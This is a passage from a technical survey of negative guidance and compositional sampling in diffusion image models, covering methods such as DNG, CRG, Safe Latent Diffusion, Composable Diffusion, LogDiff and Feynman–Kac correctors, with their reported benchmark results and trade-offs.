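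The raw estimate of p tends to fall too easily. An unconditional model can denoise any image reasonably well, but a model of cats makes large errors on a truck, so the evidence against cats can get much stronger than the evidence for them. DNG therefore shrinks each update, typically to about a fifth of its size, adds a small upward bias and keeps p between fixed limits. The starting value is also tuned: Koulischer and colleagues used 1% for CIFAR-10, although each class makes up 10% of the data. Because of these adjustments, p is better understood as a control signal than as a calibrated probability.

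They tested DNG by removing one class at a time from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they set each method to leave very few images of the unwanted class, DNG had a better FID than a constant weight and kept the remaining classes closer to their proper proportions. This was true for all four classes they tried on CIFAR-10.

There is less evidence for text prompts. Koulischer and colleagues wrote five prompts that imply an object without naming it, such as "English breakfast", which usually produces an egg. DNG and an ordinary negative prompt both removed the egg. With an unrelated negative prompt about a skyline, DNG's weight fell to zero and the picture hardly changed, while the ordinary method altered details such as a teacup. Koulischer and colleagues used settings specific to each prompt and didn't check the removals with an object detector.

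### Concept Removal Guidance

Choi and colleagues identify two problems with using the odds for text prompts. One is that when p is near 1, a small error in p causes a large error in the weight. In the table above, the correct push at p = 0.99 is 99 × 0.02 = 1.98. An estimate of 0.999 would raise the weight to 999 and make the push about ten times too strong.

In practice, they more often found that the estimated probability stayed low even when the unwanted content was present, so DNG barely acted. They attribute this to text concepts being vague. In CIFAR-10, an image that isn't an airplane must belong to one of nine other classes, but an image without violence could show anything else, and the model has no single prediction for all those possibilities.

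Tuning did not solve both problems. The experiments used nudity as the unwanted concept, a standard test for these methods, and counted the images that a detector flagged. On P4D, a set of prompts for testing safeguards, raising λ₀ from 1 to 10 increased the flagged share from 52% to 64%. Making each update of p four times as large instead lowered the share to 13%, but it worsened FID on harmless captions from 53.6 to 57.3 and caused saturated or blurred images. Capping the weight reduced the damage but let more unwanted content through. All these figures come from Choi and colleagues' own implementation of DNG, which combines the wanted and unwanted prompts differently from the original.

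Their own method, Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), replaces the probability with a score for how strongly the concept is present. At each step, the score depends on

‖ε(x, c) − ε(x)‖² − ‖ε(x, c) − ε(x, n)‖²

This evidence is large when the prediction for the wanted prompt is far from the unconditional prediction but close to the prediction for n. CRG sums the evidence over the steps so far and adds an estimate based on the predicted clean image, weighted by k.

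If the total score S is below a threshold τ, CRG leaves the prediction for the wanted prompt alone. Otherwise it looks for the smallest change that brings the score down to the threshold. Because the score is linear in the new prediction, the solution is a projection:

ε̃ = ε(x, c) − wΔ, where Δ = ε(x, n) − ε(x) and w = (S − τ)/(k‖Δ‖²)

The weight grows in proportion to the excess score, whereas the odds grow elevenfold between p = 0.9 and p = 0.99. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Choi and colleagues also multiplied w by 1.8 to make removal more reliable, so the change is larger than the minimum needed to meet the threshold.

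The results on that model were:

| Method | Flagged, P4D | Flagged, MMA-Diffusion | CLIP, harmless captions | FID, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 85% | 95% | 31.10 | – |
| Constant negative guidance | 34% | 45% | 30.49 | 51.7 |
| DNG | 23% | 14% | 30.79 | 56.0 |
| CRG | 3% | 16% | 30.85 | 36.1 |

MMA-Diffusion is another set of test prompts. FID here compares each method's images with those of the unguided model, so it measures how much the method changes pictures that needed no correction. CRG changes them least, although its FID of 36 still indicates a considerable change.

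CRG's advantage over DNG is smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model. Both methods reduced the flagged share on MMA-Diffusion to 2.4%, and DNG had a slightly better FID, 34.1 compared with 35.5. On P4D, CRG still did better, with a flagged share of 6% compared with 13%.

Choi and colleagues also removed Van Gogh's style and asked 30 people to name the artist of each image. They recognised Van Gogh in 84% of the images for that style without guidance, 38% with a constant negative prompt and 26% with CRG. Their accuracy on other artists was 80% without guidance and 82% with CRG, which suggests that CRG did not damage those styles. But the accuracy of GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, on the other artists fell from 90% to 78%, so the claim that CRG leaves unrelated styles intact depends partly on who is judging.

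### Exclusion with an adjustable target

CRG's threshold controls a score, so it does not tell the user which distribution the finished images follow. Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, begin with the distribution instead:

p(x)[1 − p(n|x)]^λ

At λ = 0 this is the model's ordinary output, and larger values give less weight to images that may show the unwanted thing. An image with a 50% probability of showing it keeps half its weight at λ = 1 and a quarter at λ = 2, while one with a 1% probability keeps 98% at λ = 2.

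For λ other than 1, adding noise and excluding no longer commute, so guidance alone misses the target even with exact odds. Takagi and Sugiyama generate many samples together, train a small classifier on them during sampling to estimate p(n|x), and duplicate or discard samples to correct the remaining error. The result approaches the target as the number of samples grows. They point out that DNG's estimate of the odds has an error with no known bound, which extra computation can't reduce. Their method can still use DNG, or any other negative guidance, to propose each step. The method came close to the true target on mixtures of Gaussians and gave better trade-offs than existing methods in a test with a trained image model. It has to run a whole batch of samples even when the user wants a single image.

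*Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) excludes unwanted content more strictly. It subtracts the unwanted distribution from the wanted one, which makes the density negative in some regions. Its sampler never enters those regions and leaves a buffer zone around them unsampled. The buffer adds a margin of safety, but the sampler loses any acceptable images inside it.

### Models that generate in a few steps

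All the methods that act on noise predictions rely on correcting the image repeatedly as it is generated. Developers train some faster models to generate an image in one to eight steps, usually without guidance. If a one-step model subtracts the prediction for a negative prompt, it subtracts one nearly finished picture from another. The result is a blend of the two, with no later steps to repair it.

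Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts*, measured the failure on FLUX.1-schnell. When the model generated images in one step, 44% lacked the unwanted feature without a negative prompt, and none did when the negative prompt was applied through ordinary guidance. Their method, Negative-Away Steer Attention (NASA), raised the share to 99%. NASA works inside the network, before the image forms. In a cross-attention layer, each part of the image collects information from the words of the prompt. NASA computes this information separately for the wanted and unwanted prompts, as Z⁺ and Z⁻, and passes on Z⁺ − αZ⁻, where α is fixed.

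A fixed α has the same weakness as a constant guidance weight, since it pushes equally hard where the unwanted thing is absent. Guo and Du address this with value sign flip (VSF). In attention, every word has a key, which determines how strongly each part of the image responds to it, and a value, which is the information it contributes. VSF puts the words of both prompts into one list, keeps all the keys and multiplies the values of the unwanted words by −α. The output for one part of the image is then

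WZ⁺ − α(1 − W)Z⁻

where W is the share of its attention that goes to the wanted prompt. A part that responds strongly to "umbrella" in the negative prompt receives a strong correction, while a part that doesn't respond receives almost none. Relative to the wanted information, the correction has weight α(1 − W)/W, which has the same form as the odds. But W and 1 − W always add up to one, so the two terms themselves cannot grow without limit. An attention share is also not a probability that the object is present, so the resemblance to exact exclusion is only approximate.

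Guo and Du found that flipping the whole text representation of the unwanted words, which also flips the keys, had almost no effect. They suspect that flipped keys direct the correction to the parts of the image that least resemble the unwanted thing.

They tested VSF on 200 difficult pairs of prompts, in which the negative prompt names an essential part of the subject, such as the wheels of a bicycle. A language model that can read images judged the results:

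| Method | Unwanted part absent | Wanted prompt followed | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.968 |
| NASA | 38.0% | 97.0% | 0.867 |
| VSF, quality setting | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.986 |
| VSF, strong setting | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.952 |
| Ordinary negative prompt, 28-step model | 30.0% | 100.0% | 0.956 |

NASA's fall from 99% to 38% reflects how much harder these prompts are. Nguyen and colleagues typically asked for something like a photo of a person but not a man, which many ordinary pictures satisfy, whereas a bicycle without wheels is rare in any training set. Human judges checked only 20 images per method and found the unwanted part absent in 55% of those from VSF's quality setting and 15% of those from NASA. GPT-4o's image generator did better than VSF, at 70.5%, but took 47 seconds per image instead of three.

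Negative guidance applied to attention features can also exclude several things at once. In one example from *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a negative prompt with "stethoscope" and "man" removed the stethoscope and replaced the man with a woman. In another, raising the guidance strength gradually reduced the greenery in a city park until little or none remained. These are selected examples, so they show that the control is possible but not how often it works.

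### Safe Latent Diffusion and its successors

Much of the research on negative guidance is about safety. Patrick Schramowski and colleagues introduced an early version in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), after finding that Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images even for some prompts that did not mention such material. Because the model learned to represent this content in training, the method can steer image generation away from the model's own prediction for it.

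Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) gives each position in the image its own weight. As Koulischer and colleagues describe it, SLD pushes only where the prediction for the user's prompt minus the prediction for the unwanted content is below a threshold. The weight there is proportional to the size of the difference, up to a maximum. SLD starts after the first few steps and adds momentum, so a correction continues briefly after the condition that triggered it ends. These rules were an early attempt to make the push depend on the image, but they do not come from a target density.

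Jain and colleagues compared SLD with later methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, again with nudity as the unwanted content:

| Method | Flagged, I2P | Flagged, P4D | Flagged, MMA-Diffusion | FID, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 17.8% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 16.7 |
| SLD, medium | 4.0% | 68.2% | 65.7% | 21.2 |
| SLD, maximum | 1.7% | 35.8% | 52.1% | 28.8 |
| Standard negative prompt | 0.7% | 24.0% | 44.4% | 18.3 |
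| TraSCE | 0.5% | 4.0% | 16.6% | 17.4 |

I2P is a set of prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected to measure inappropriate output. The standard negative prompt suppressed more nudity than SLD's maximum setting and did less damage to harmless images, but it was less effective against violence. A detector flagged violence in 95% of images with the standard negative prompt, 50% with TraSCE and 40% with SLD's maximum setting. Jain and colleagues treat these figures as rough because violence is hard to define and detect.

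The rates depend heavily on how each group runs the test. Choi and colleagues measured 29% for TraSCE on P4D, seven times the figure above, even though they used a higher detector threshold, which should have flagged fewer images. They also used different negative prompts and measured FID against different images. In both studies, the researchers' own method had the best overall results, so an independent test with common settings would be more convincing than either.

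A low FID can also hide damage to particular subjects. When Jain and colleagues used TraSCE to exclude one kind of object at a time from a set of ten, a classifier recognised the excluded object in 0.06% of images, but its accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 55.8%. Accuracy on the other objects fell less with methods that edit the model's weights, partly because those methods used a list of things to preserve.

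Later safety methods are meant to leave images for harmless prompts unchanged. *SafeCFG* (2024) attributes the loss of quality to applying the same negative strength to clean and harmful content, and adjusts the strength according to how harmful the content appears. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) uses a separate safety classifier, which can estimate the probability that an image is safe, 1 − p, so its gradient provides the exclusion term without calculating the odds. In the paper's example, increasing the strength barely changed the picture for a harmless prompt and gradually removed unsafe content from the other picture, with some loss of fidelity.

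That method pushes hardest at the start of generation, whereas Ban and colleagues advise starting later. The aims differ, since Ban and colleagues want to remove one object and keep the rest of the picture, while a safety system can accept a completely different picture if the unsafe content is gone. The type of signal also matters. A classifier that detects nothing unsafe in an early image gives almost no push, but an ordinary negative prompt pushes regardless.

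## Combining several conditions

A user may want a horse on either a sandy beach or a grass plain, on a day that is not sunny. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, split this request into short prompts joined by logical operators:

"a horse" AND ("a sandy beach" OR "grass plains") AND NOT "sunny"

Image generators often mix up details when a long prompt contains several of them. Splitting the prompt into shorter ones, running the network on each, and combining the predictions can help, but the combined formula has to match what the user meant, and the sampler has to draw from the distribution it defines.

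### AND, OR and NOT on densities

Let p₁ and p₂ be the densities for two conditions, with scores s₁ and s₂:

| Request | Density | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 AND 2 | proportional to p₁(x)p₂(x) | s₁ + s₂ |
| 1 OR 2 | w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) | r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ |
| 1 AND NOT 2 | proportional to p₁(x)/p₂(x)^a | s₁ − a·s₂ |

In the OR row, w₁ and w₂ are the shares of samples the user wants from each distribution, and they add up to one. The factor r₁ = w₁p₁(x)/(w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x)) is the probability that x came from the first distribution, and r₂ = 1 − r₁.

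The AND row is a product of experts, an idea Geoffrey Hinton developed in 2002 for combining simple models. The experts' probabilities are multiplied, so any one expert can effectively rule out a sample by assigning it a probability near zero.

### Composable Diffusion

The plain product of two conditional densities counts the model's general tendencies twice, which is usually not what a user wants from two prompts. Suppose 90% of a model's images show daytime, and neither "a red car" nor "a brick house" changes this. Multiplying the two conditional densities gives daytime a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and night a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Almost 99% of the images would then show daytime, although neither prompt mentions it.

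Liu and colleagues avoid this in Composable Diffusion by starting from Bayes' rule. If the conditions are independent given x,

p(x|c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(x) ∏ p(cᵢ|x) ∝ p(x) ∏ [p(x|cᵢ)/p(x)]

The general preferences p(x) now count once, and daytime keeps its 90%. Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the product into a sum of differences from the unconditional score. In terms of noise predictions, with a guidance weight for each condition, the rule is

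ε̃ = ε(x) + Σ γᵢ[ε(x, cᵢ) − ε(x)]

With one condition, this is classifier-free guidance.

The independence assumption means that once we know the image, learning that one condition holds tells us nothing more about the other. This is true of clean images whenever the image determines whether each condition holds, but it can fail for noisy images. Suppose a user enters the condition "+1" twice in the example with data at −1 and +1. At x = 0.5 and σ = 1, the correct push towards +1 is still 0.54, but the rule counts the same evidence twice and gives a push of 1.08.

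Liu and colleagues tested the rule on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes. Each training image contained one to five objects and a label with the position of just one of them. They then asked for objects at several positions and used a classifier to check whether all of them were there:

| Positions requested | Composable Diffusion | Earlier energy-based model |
|---|---|---|
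| 1 | 86.4% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 59.2% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 31.4% | 7.3% |

If each position succeeded independently 86.4% of the time, two would succeed together in 75% of images and three in 65%. The actual rates are much lower, so combining the conditions causes errors beyond those of the single-condition model. Relations between objects, such as a cube to the left of a cylinder, were harder still. Accuracy fell from 60.4% for one relation to 2.8% for three.

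### Why OR needs normalising constants

Sampling from a mixture requires comparing how likely each point x is under each distribution, and scores do not contain this information. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, used networks that output an energy, which gives the log density up to an unknown additive constant. The energies alone do not fix the mixture's proportions. If the constants for two energies differ by 2, the ratio of the proportions changes by a factor of e², about 7.4, and an intended 50:50 split becomes 88:12.

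They assumed that the constants were equal, and their estimates supported this for the models they tested. When they asked for an object in one of two places, 43% of the images had it in the first and 41% in the second.

An ordinary diffusion network doesn't output an energy, so people often average the scores instead. This gives the score of √(p₁p₂), which is a form of AND. For example, if two Gaussians have variance 1 and are centred at −3 and +3, averaging their scores gives the score of a Gaussian centred at 0, where neither original has many samples. A mixture of the two has a cluster at each centre. At x = 1, the mixture's score is about +2, towards the nearer cluster, while the averaged score is −1.

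### Why NOT needs another concept

The density 1/p₂(x) keeps growing as x moves away from the unwanted concept, so its total over all possible images is infinite. Du, Li and Mordatch found that sampling from a negation alone produced chaotic textures, which lacked the concept but were useless. They also note that a negation depends on context, since the opposite of "alive" may be "dead" but not "inanimate". They therefore combine each negation with a second concept that supplies plausible images. For example, "smiling" AND NOT "male" produced smiling women.

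In tests with rendered objects, specifying a position AND NOT a colour reduced how often that colour appeared from 20% to 10%, and the accuracy of the position from 98% to 87%. Ruling out four of the five colours, one after another, produced the fifth in 98% of images.

A second concept does not always make the density valid. Let the wanted distribution be N(0, 1) and the unwanted one N(1, 0.25), which is narrower. The logarithm of p₁/p₂^a is

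−x²/2 + 2a(x − 1)² + constant

The coefficient of x² is −(1 − 4a)/2, so the density is a Gaussian only while a is below 0.25:

| Power a | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.2 | −4 | 5 |
| 0.24 | −24 | 25 |
| 0.25 or more | none | none |

The problem arises in the tails, where a narrow density shrinks faster than a wide one, so dividing by the narrow density eventually outweighs the other factors. Well before the resulting density can no longer be normalized, its mass shifts to regions where the target distribution has practically no samples.

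Garipov, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes*, show the same effect for a similar pair of Gaussians and propose an alternative called the contrast:

p₁(x)²/(p₁(x) + p₂(x))

This never exceeds p₁(x), so its total is finite. The exclusion target p(x)[1 − p(n|x)] from the work on negative prompts also has a finite total, because it never exceeds p(x).

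### Weights that depend on the image

A classifier's probabilities can supply the information that scores lack. Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, call their method LogDiff. Write pₜ(A|x) for the probability that the finished image will satisfy A, given the noisy image x, and δ_A for the conditional score for A minus the unconditional score. If A and B cannot both be true, the steering term for A OR B is

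[pₜ(A|x)δ_A + pₜ(B|x)δ_B] / [pₜ(A|x) + pₜ(B|x)]

The weight is larger for whichever condition the image is already closer to. This version of OR keeps the proportions of the training data, so if red objects are four times as common as yellow ones, "red OR yellow" produces red objects 80% of the time.

AND adds the two differences, as in Composable Diffusion, and NOT multiplies the difference by minus the odds. Alesiani and colleagues give a separate OR rule for conditions that are independent given the noisy image. They prove that any formula built from these steps has an exact score if every AND joins independent parts and every OR joins parts that are independent or mutually exclusive. The independence must hold at every noise level.

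They compared LogDiff with constant weights on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with labelled shapes and colours. A classifier checked whether each image satisfied the request:

| Request | Constant weights | LogDiff |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| NOT | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| OR, mutually exclusive | 63.3% | 94.3% |
| OR, both possible | 74.4% | 96.0% |
| Random formula with five AND/OR operators | 57.9% | 87.6% |

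The two methods give identical AND results because they use the same rule for AND. The Gaussian example suggests that with constant weights, "red OR yellow" could produce orange.

Constant weights did slightly better on NOT in this test, but worse on photographs of faces. With constant weights, 75% of the face images satisfied the negation, compared with 80% for LogDiff, and the FID was worse, at 32.9 compared with 23.6. LogDiff still depends on accurate probabilities, and its NOT rule is as sensitive to errors in them as other methods based on the odds are.

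### Projective composition

Suppose one model generates scenes with a single object in the lower left and another generates scenes with a single object in the upper right. A user who combines them probably wants both objects in one scene. But neither model produces such a scene, so the plain product gives it zero density. The Bayes rule of Composable Diffusion does too, because its density is zero wherever one of the conditional densities is zero.

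In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) conclude that the user must also specify which features each model should control. Let pᵢ be the distribution of images from model i, and let Πᵢ be a function that extracts the features that model should control, such as the pixels around the lower-left corner. A distribution p̂ is a projective composition of p₁, …, pₖ if, for every i, Πᵢ(x) has the same distribution whether x comes from p̂ or from pᵢ. In the example, the lower-left corner should look as it does under the first model, and the upper-right corner as it does under the second.

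This definition states a goal but does not say how to reach it. To reach it, Bradley and colleagues use the density

p_b(x) ∏ [pᵢ(x)/p_b(x)]

where p_b is a background distribution. Composable Diffusion is the special case in which the background is the unconditional model.

A scene with two pixels shows how much the background matters. In an empty scene both pixels are dark, with brightness (0, 0). The first object changes this to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 1). Let each distribution be a narrow Gaussian around its brightness values, all with the same variance:

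| Background | Centre of the combined distribution |
|---|---|
| None (plain product) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Scenes with one object, half of them with each | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Empty scenes | (1, 1) |

Combining the models produces two full objects only when the background is empty. Each model's score difference from an empty background changes one pixel and leaves the other unchanged, so the two changes add up.

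Bradley and colleagues call the general condition factorised conditionals. The pixels must divide into non-overlapping groups, one for each model and one for the background. The groups must be independent in the background distribution, and each model must differ from the background only in its own group. One could then sample from a model by taking a background image and overwriting that model's group. Under this condition, the formula gives a projective composition, and the ordinary random sampler draws from it exactly. The sampler does not need the groups as input.

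### More objects than in training

Bradley and colleagues tested the theory on CLEVR by combining up to nine positions:

| Images in each conditional model | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One object at a fixed position | Empty scenes | Works for several objects, then gets worse |
| One object at a fixed position | One object at a random position | Fails, often with no objects at all |
| One object at a fixed position and up to four others at random | One to five objects at random | Extends beyond five objects, with artefacts at high numbers |

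In the setting with empty scenes, objects cast shadows on one another and can overlap, so the pixel groups are not fully independent. This dependence matters more as the number of objects grows.

The cluttered scenes in the last row resemble those that Liu and colleagues used. In their scenes, the unconditional model acts roughly like a background of independent clutter, and each condition adds one definite object. This helps explain why Composable Diffusion can go beyond its training examples even though its derivation from Bayes' rule does not allow for that.

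Most prompts concern style or subject, which do not belong to particular pixels. Bradley and colleagues prove that the formula still works if some smooth, invertible transformation of the image separates the features, even if nobody knows the transformation. But their guarantee that ordinary sampling works covers only rotations and reflections, which leave the distribution of the added noise unchanged.

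A sampler can fail to reach a valid target, as happened with some colour combinations. Combining yellow objects with blue, cyan or magenta ones worked, but combining them with brown, grey, green or red ones did not. Against the grey background of these scenes, yellow differs mainly in the blue channel, so it combines easily with colours that leave that channel unchanged. The other pairs also have a correct composition in theory, but samplers failed to produce it even with added corrector steps.

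Bradley and colleagues found that the text prompt "photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat" but gave unexpected results with "photo of a horse", because both animal prompts control the subject. Liu and colleagues had similar failures combining "a bird" with "a flower". The prompts they combined successfully often implied different places in the picture, such as a horse in front of a field of flowers.

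### Why summed scores miss the target

Even when the product is the right target, summing scores has the same problem as guidance on a single condition. The sum is the score obtained by adding noise to each density and then multiplying, rather than multiplying first and then adding noise. The two orders give the same score at every noise level only in special cases, such as factorised conditionals.

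Take the plain product of two identical distributions, both N(0, 1), which is N(0, 0.5):

| Noise variance v | Variance of the product with noise added | Variance implied by the summed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At high noise, the summed score is nearly twice as strong as it should be. The random sampler ends with a variance of 0.33 instead of 0.5. The deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise to counteract the excess, and when it starts at σ = 80, its final variance is below 0.001, so its samples are nearly identical.

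Subtracting the unconditional score reduces the error but does not remove it. If the unconditional distribution is N(0, 2) and two conditions each give N(0, 1), Composable Diffusion's target distribution has a variance of 0.67. The calculation is the same as for guiding with one condition at γ = 2, so the random sampler gives 0.58 and the deterministic one 0.50.

OR does not have this problem, because adding noise to a mixture gives the same result as mixing the noisy distributions. *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (2026) finds the same difference between AND and OR in diffusion models for discrete data such as text. Its AND rule depends on whether one multiplies the densities before or after adding noise, while its OR and NOT rules do not.

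### MCMC and energy-based models

The summed scores are the scores of a sequence of densities that ends at the intended product, even though they are not the scores of the noisy product along the way. Du and colleagues therefore keep sampling at each noise level until the samples follow the density there, then move to the next level. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample from a distribution by making many small random moves. The simplest version, Langevin dynamics with the summed score, takes little new code because repeating the ordinary random step at the same noise level has the same effect. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) also gives each sample momentum, which helps it travel further.

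Both methods make errors when their steps are too large. A Metropolis correction, which accepts or rejects each move, can remove these errors, but it requires comparing the density before and after the move. Du and colleagues therefore trained networks that output an energy and used the energy's gradient as the score.

They tested the samplers on a product of two-dimensional distributions and on CLEVR scenes. For the two-dimensional product, the table gives the average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product, where higher is better:

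| Network and sampler | 2D product | One object | Three objects | Five objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, ordinary sampling | −6.47 | 70.8% | 66.3% | 57.4% |
| Score, Langevin | 1.79 | 75.0% | 71.8% | 60.2% |
| Score, HMC | 2.40 | 79.1% | 73.6% | 62.3% |
| Energy, ordinary sampling | −6.03 | 71.0% | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Energy, HMC with accept-or-reject | 2.72 | 91.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% |

In two dimensions, an ordinary sampler reached only −2.92 even with as many network evaluations as the MCMC methods. Extra steps therefore help much more when they let the samples settle at each noise level than when they divide the denoising into smaller steps.

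The CLEVR results are less direct evidence about composition. With one object, the combined score is just the conditional score, so there is no composition error to correct. Yet HMC raised the energy network's accuracy by 21 points with one object and by 22 points with five, so much of the gain probably comes from better sampling in general. HMC helped even more with classifier guidance on ImageNet, which also used a single condition. With the score network, it raised the share of images that a classifier assigned to the requested class from 19% under ordinary sampling to 90%.

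These methods can take five times as long as ordinary sampling. An energy network also needs an extra backward pass to obtain the score, which doubles memory use and computation.

*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) proposes a new way to train energy-based models and applies it to both AND and OR. *Energy Generative Modeling* (Wang, Xue and Dixon, 2026) removes the noise levels and uses a single energy for clean data, so adding two energies gives exactly the product that the sampler needs.

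Without noise levels, however, samples have difficulty moving between separate clusters. According to Wang, Xue and Dixon, the guaranteed speed of convergence typically falls as e^(−2ΔE), where ΔE is the height of the energy barrier between clusters, so raising the barrier by 5 would reduce that speed by a factor of about 22,000. Their experiments use only synthetic data. With eight Gaussian clusters, Langevin sampling matched the model's distribution after about 100 steps and stayed there. Following the energy gradient without noise came closest to that distribution after about 50 steps, then collapsed onto eight points.

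### Feynman–Kac correctors

In *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary steps but run many samples together. They give each sample a weight, and regularly duplicate samples with high weights and discard those with low ones.

The weights follow from a short calculation. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two noisy densities. As the noise variance grows, each density q changes at the rate ½∇²q. Their product therefore changes at the rate

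½∇²(q₁q₂) − q₁q₂(s₁ · s₂)

If we multiplied first and then added noise, only the first term would appear. The weights account for the second term. For each small amount h of noise variance that the random sampler removes, the correction is

log weight ← log weight + h(s₁ · s₂)

A sample gains weight where the two scores point the same way and loses weight where they oppose. In the example with two copies of N(0, 1), s₁ · s₂ = x²/(1 + v)², so samples far from the centre gain more weight, which widens the final variance from 0.33 to the correct 0.5. This works only if the starting noise has half its usual variance, as the product of two noise distributions does.

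For guidance with a single prompt, the corresponding weight is ½γ(γ − 1)h‖s_c − s_u‖², where s_c and s_u are the conditional and unconditional scores. The same squared difference appears in Jiang and Ma's formula for the deterministic sampler. Computing either weight takes almost no extra computation, because the sampler already has both scores.

The main drawback of resampling is the number of samples it needs. On Stable Diffusion XL, Skreta and colleagues found that it filled each batch with nearly identical images, so they generated 64 samples for each image they kept. They also tried a weaker version, with smaller weights and resampling during only part of the process, which gave about 16 distinct images from 1,024 samples. On eight prompts that asked for two objects in two different colours, the GenEval score rose from 0.16 with ordinary guidance at γ = 7.5 to 0.27 with the full correction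 at γ = 5.5 and 0.28 with the weaker version. Picking the best of 64 ordinary images would also improve the score, so it would be a fairer baseline.

Skreta and colleagues tested real products on drug design, where they wanted molecules that bind to two proteins at once. They combined a model's distributions for each protein and raised the product to a power β. A docking program predicted how strongly each molecule binds to each protein, and the table gives the average product of the two scores over 14 protein pairs, where higher is better:

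| Power β | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| 2 | 68.1 | 75.5 |

The correction made little difference for the plain product at β = 1 but helped at β = 2, where the target concentrates on the molecules that both distributions favour most. At β = 2, diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.81, and the share of valid, unique molecules fell from 94% to 88%. Results varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 in most table cells.

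Alesiani and colleagues added the same correction to LogDiff for one pair of proteins. The docking product for AND rose from 73.2 to 80.9, but the share of valid, unique molecules fell from 98% to 77%. The docking product for OR barely changed, from 73.9 to 73.5. The small change for OR is plausible because a mixture has no mismatch between noise levels for the weights to correct.

Resampling can also be combined with energy-based models. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) treats the ordinary summed-score steps as proposals and corrects them by resampling.

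### Compositional sculpting

Garipov and colleagues chose a target that classifier guidance can reach without MCMC or resampling. They start from an equal mixture of two models and imagine two independent guesses about which model produced a finished image x. Each guess names the first model with probability p₁(x)/(p₁(x) + p₂(x)). Keeping only the cases in which one guess names the first model and the other names the second gives

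p₁(x)p₂(x)/(p₁(x) + p₂(x))

This is the harmonic mean of the two densities, up to a constant. Like the product, it is high only where both densities are high. If both guesses are the first model, the result is the contrast, which replaces AND NOT.

The guesses are independent given the finished image but not given a noisy one, so Garipov and colleagues train a classifier to predict them jointly at every noise level, using samples from the models themselves. A perfect classifier would capture the dependence that summing the scores leaves out, and ordinary sampling with the classifier's gradient would then draw from exactly the target distribution.

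One experiment tested this with three models of coloured handwritten digits. The first generated cyan digits below 4, the second generated cyan and beige digits below 2, and the third generated cyan and beige even digits below 4. Combining all three produced only cyan zeros, the one kind of image that all three models generate. Using the first model's label twice, without the others, produced cyan threes, which neither of the other models generates.

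They also applied the method to GFlowNets, models that build an object piece by piece, and combined three of them, each favouring a different property of a molecule. The combined model's samples scored high on all three properties 49% of the time, compared with 5%, 5% and 13% for the separate models.

The harmonic mean is also the target of Composable Diffusion when the unconditional distribution is an equal mixture of the two conditional ones. In the two-pixel scene, this target therefore gives two half-bright pixels instead of two full objects. Although the classifier can make sampling exact, it cannot produce scenes that neither model covers.

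### Accuracy and cost

| Method | What it draws from | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Summed scores | The intended product only in special cases, such as separate pixel groups | One network run per condition and one for the reference at each step |
| Langevin or HMC on a score network | Approximately the product | Up to about five times the usual sampling time |
| HMC with accept-or-reject | The product, given enough steps | Also needs an energy network, with double the memory and computation |
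| Feynman–Kac correctors | The product, as the number of samples grows | A large batch, which may contain few distinct results |
| Compositional sculpting | The harmonic mean or contrast | Training a classifier for each set of models, and its gradient at each step |
| LogDiff | The logical formula, if the parts are independent or mutually exclusive as required | Accurate probabilities at every noise level |

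Summing the scores is enough when the conditions control separate features. When the features overlap, extra MCMC steps are the easiest correction to try because they need no new training. Feynman–Kac correctors are a better choice when a user can generate many samples and needs only a few good results, as in drug design.

These corrections don't help if the product itself is the wrong target. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the example of one model trained on shapes and another trained on colours. The shape model's predictions about colour are arbitrary, but the product includes them at every position. A single weight per model cannot fix this because it scales the useful and arbitrary predictions together. The paper's method, FactorDiff, instead lets the combination vary by position.

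Developers can also train models whose features are easier to recombine. In *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models*, Wang, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to detect recombined samples and used its feedback to make them more plausible. In a synthetic test, simple recombination moved samples off the data manifold. Their average squared distance from the centre of the data was 7.6, compared with 4.0 for real samples. Training with the feedback reduced that distance to 4.1.

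## When the objectives conflict

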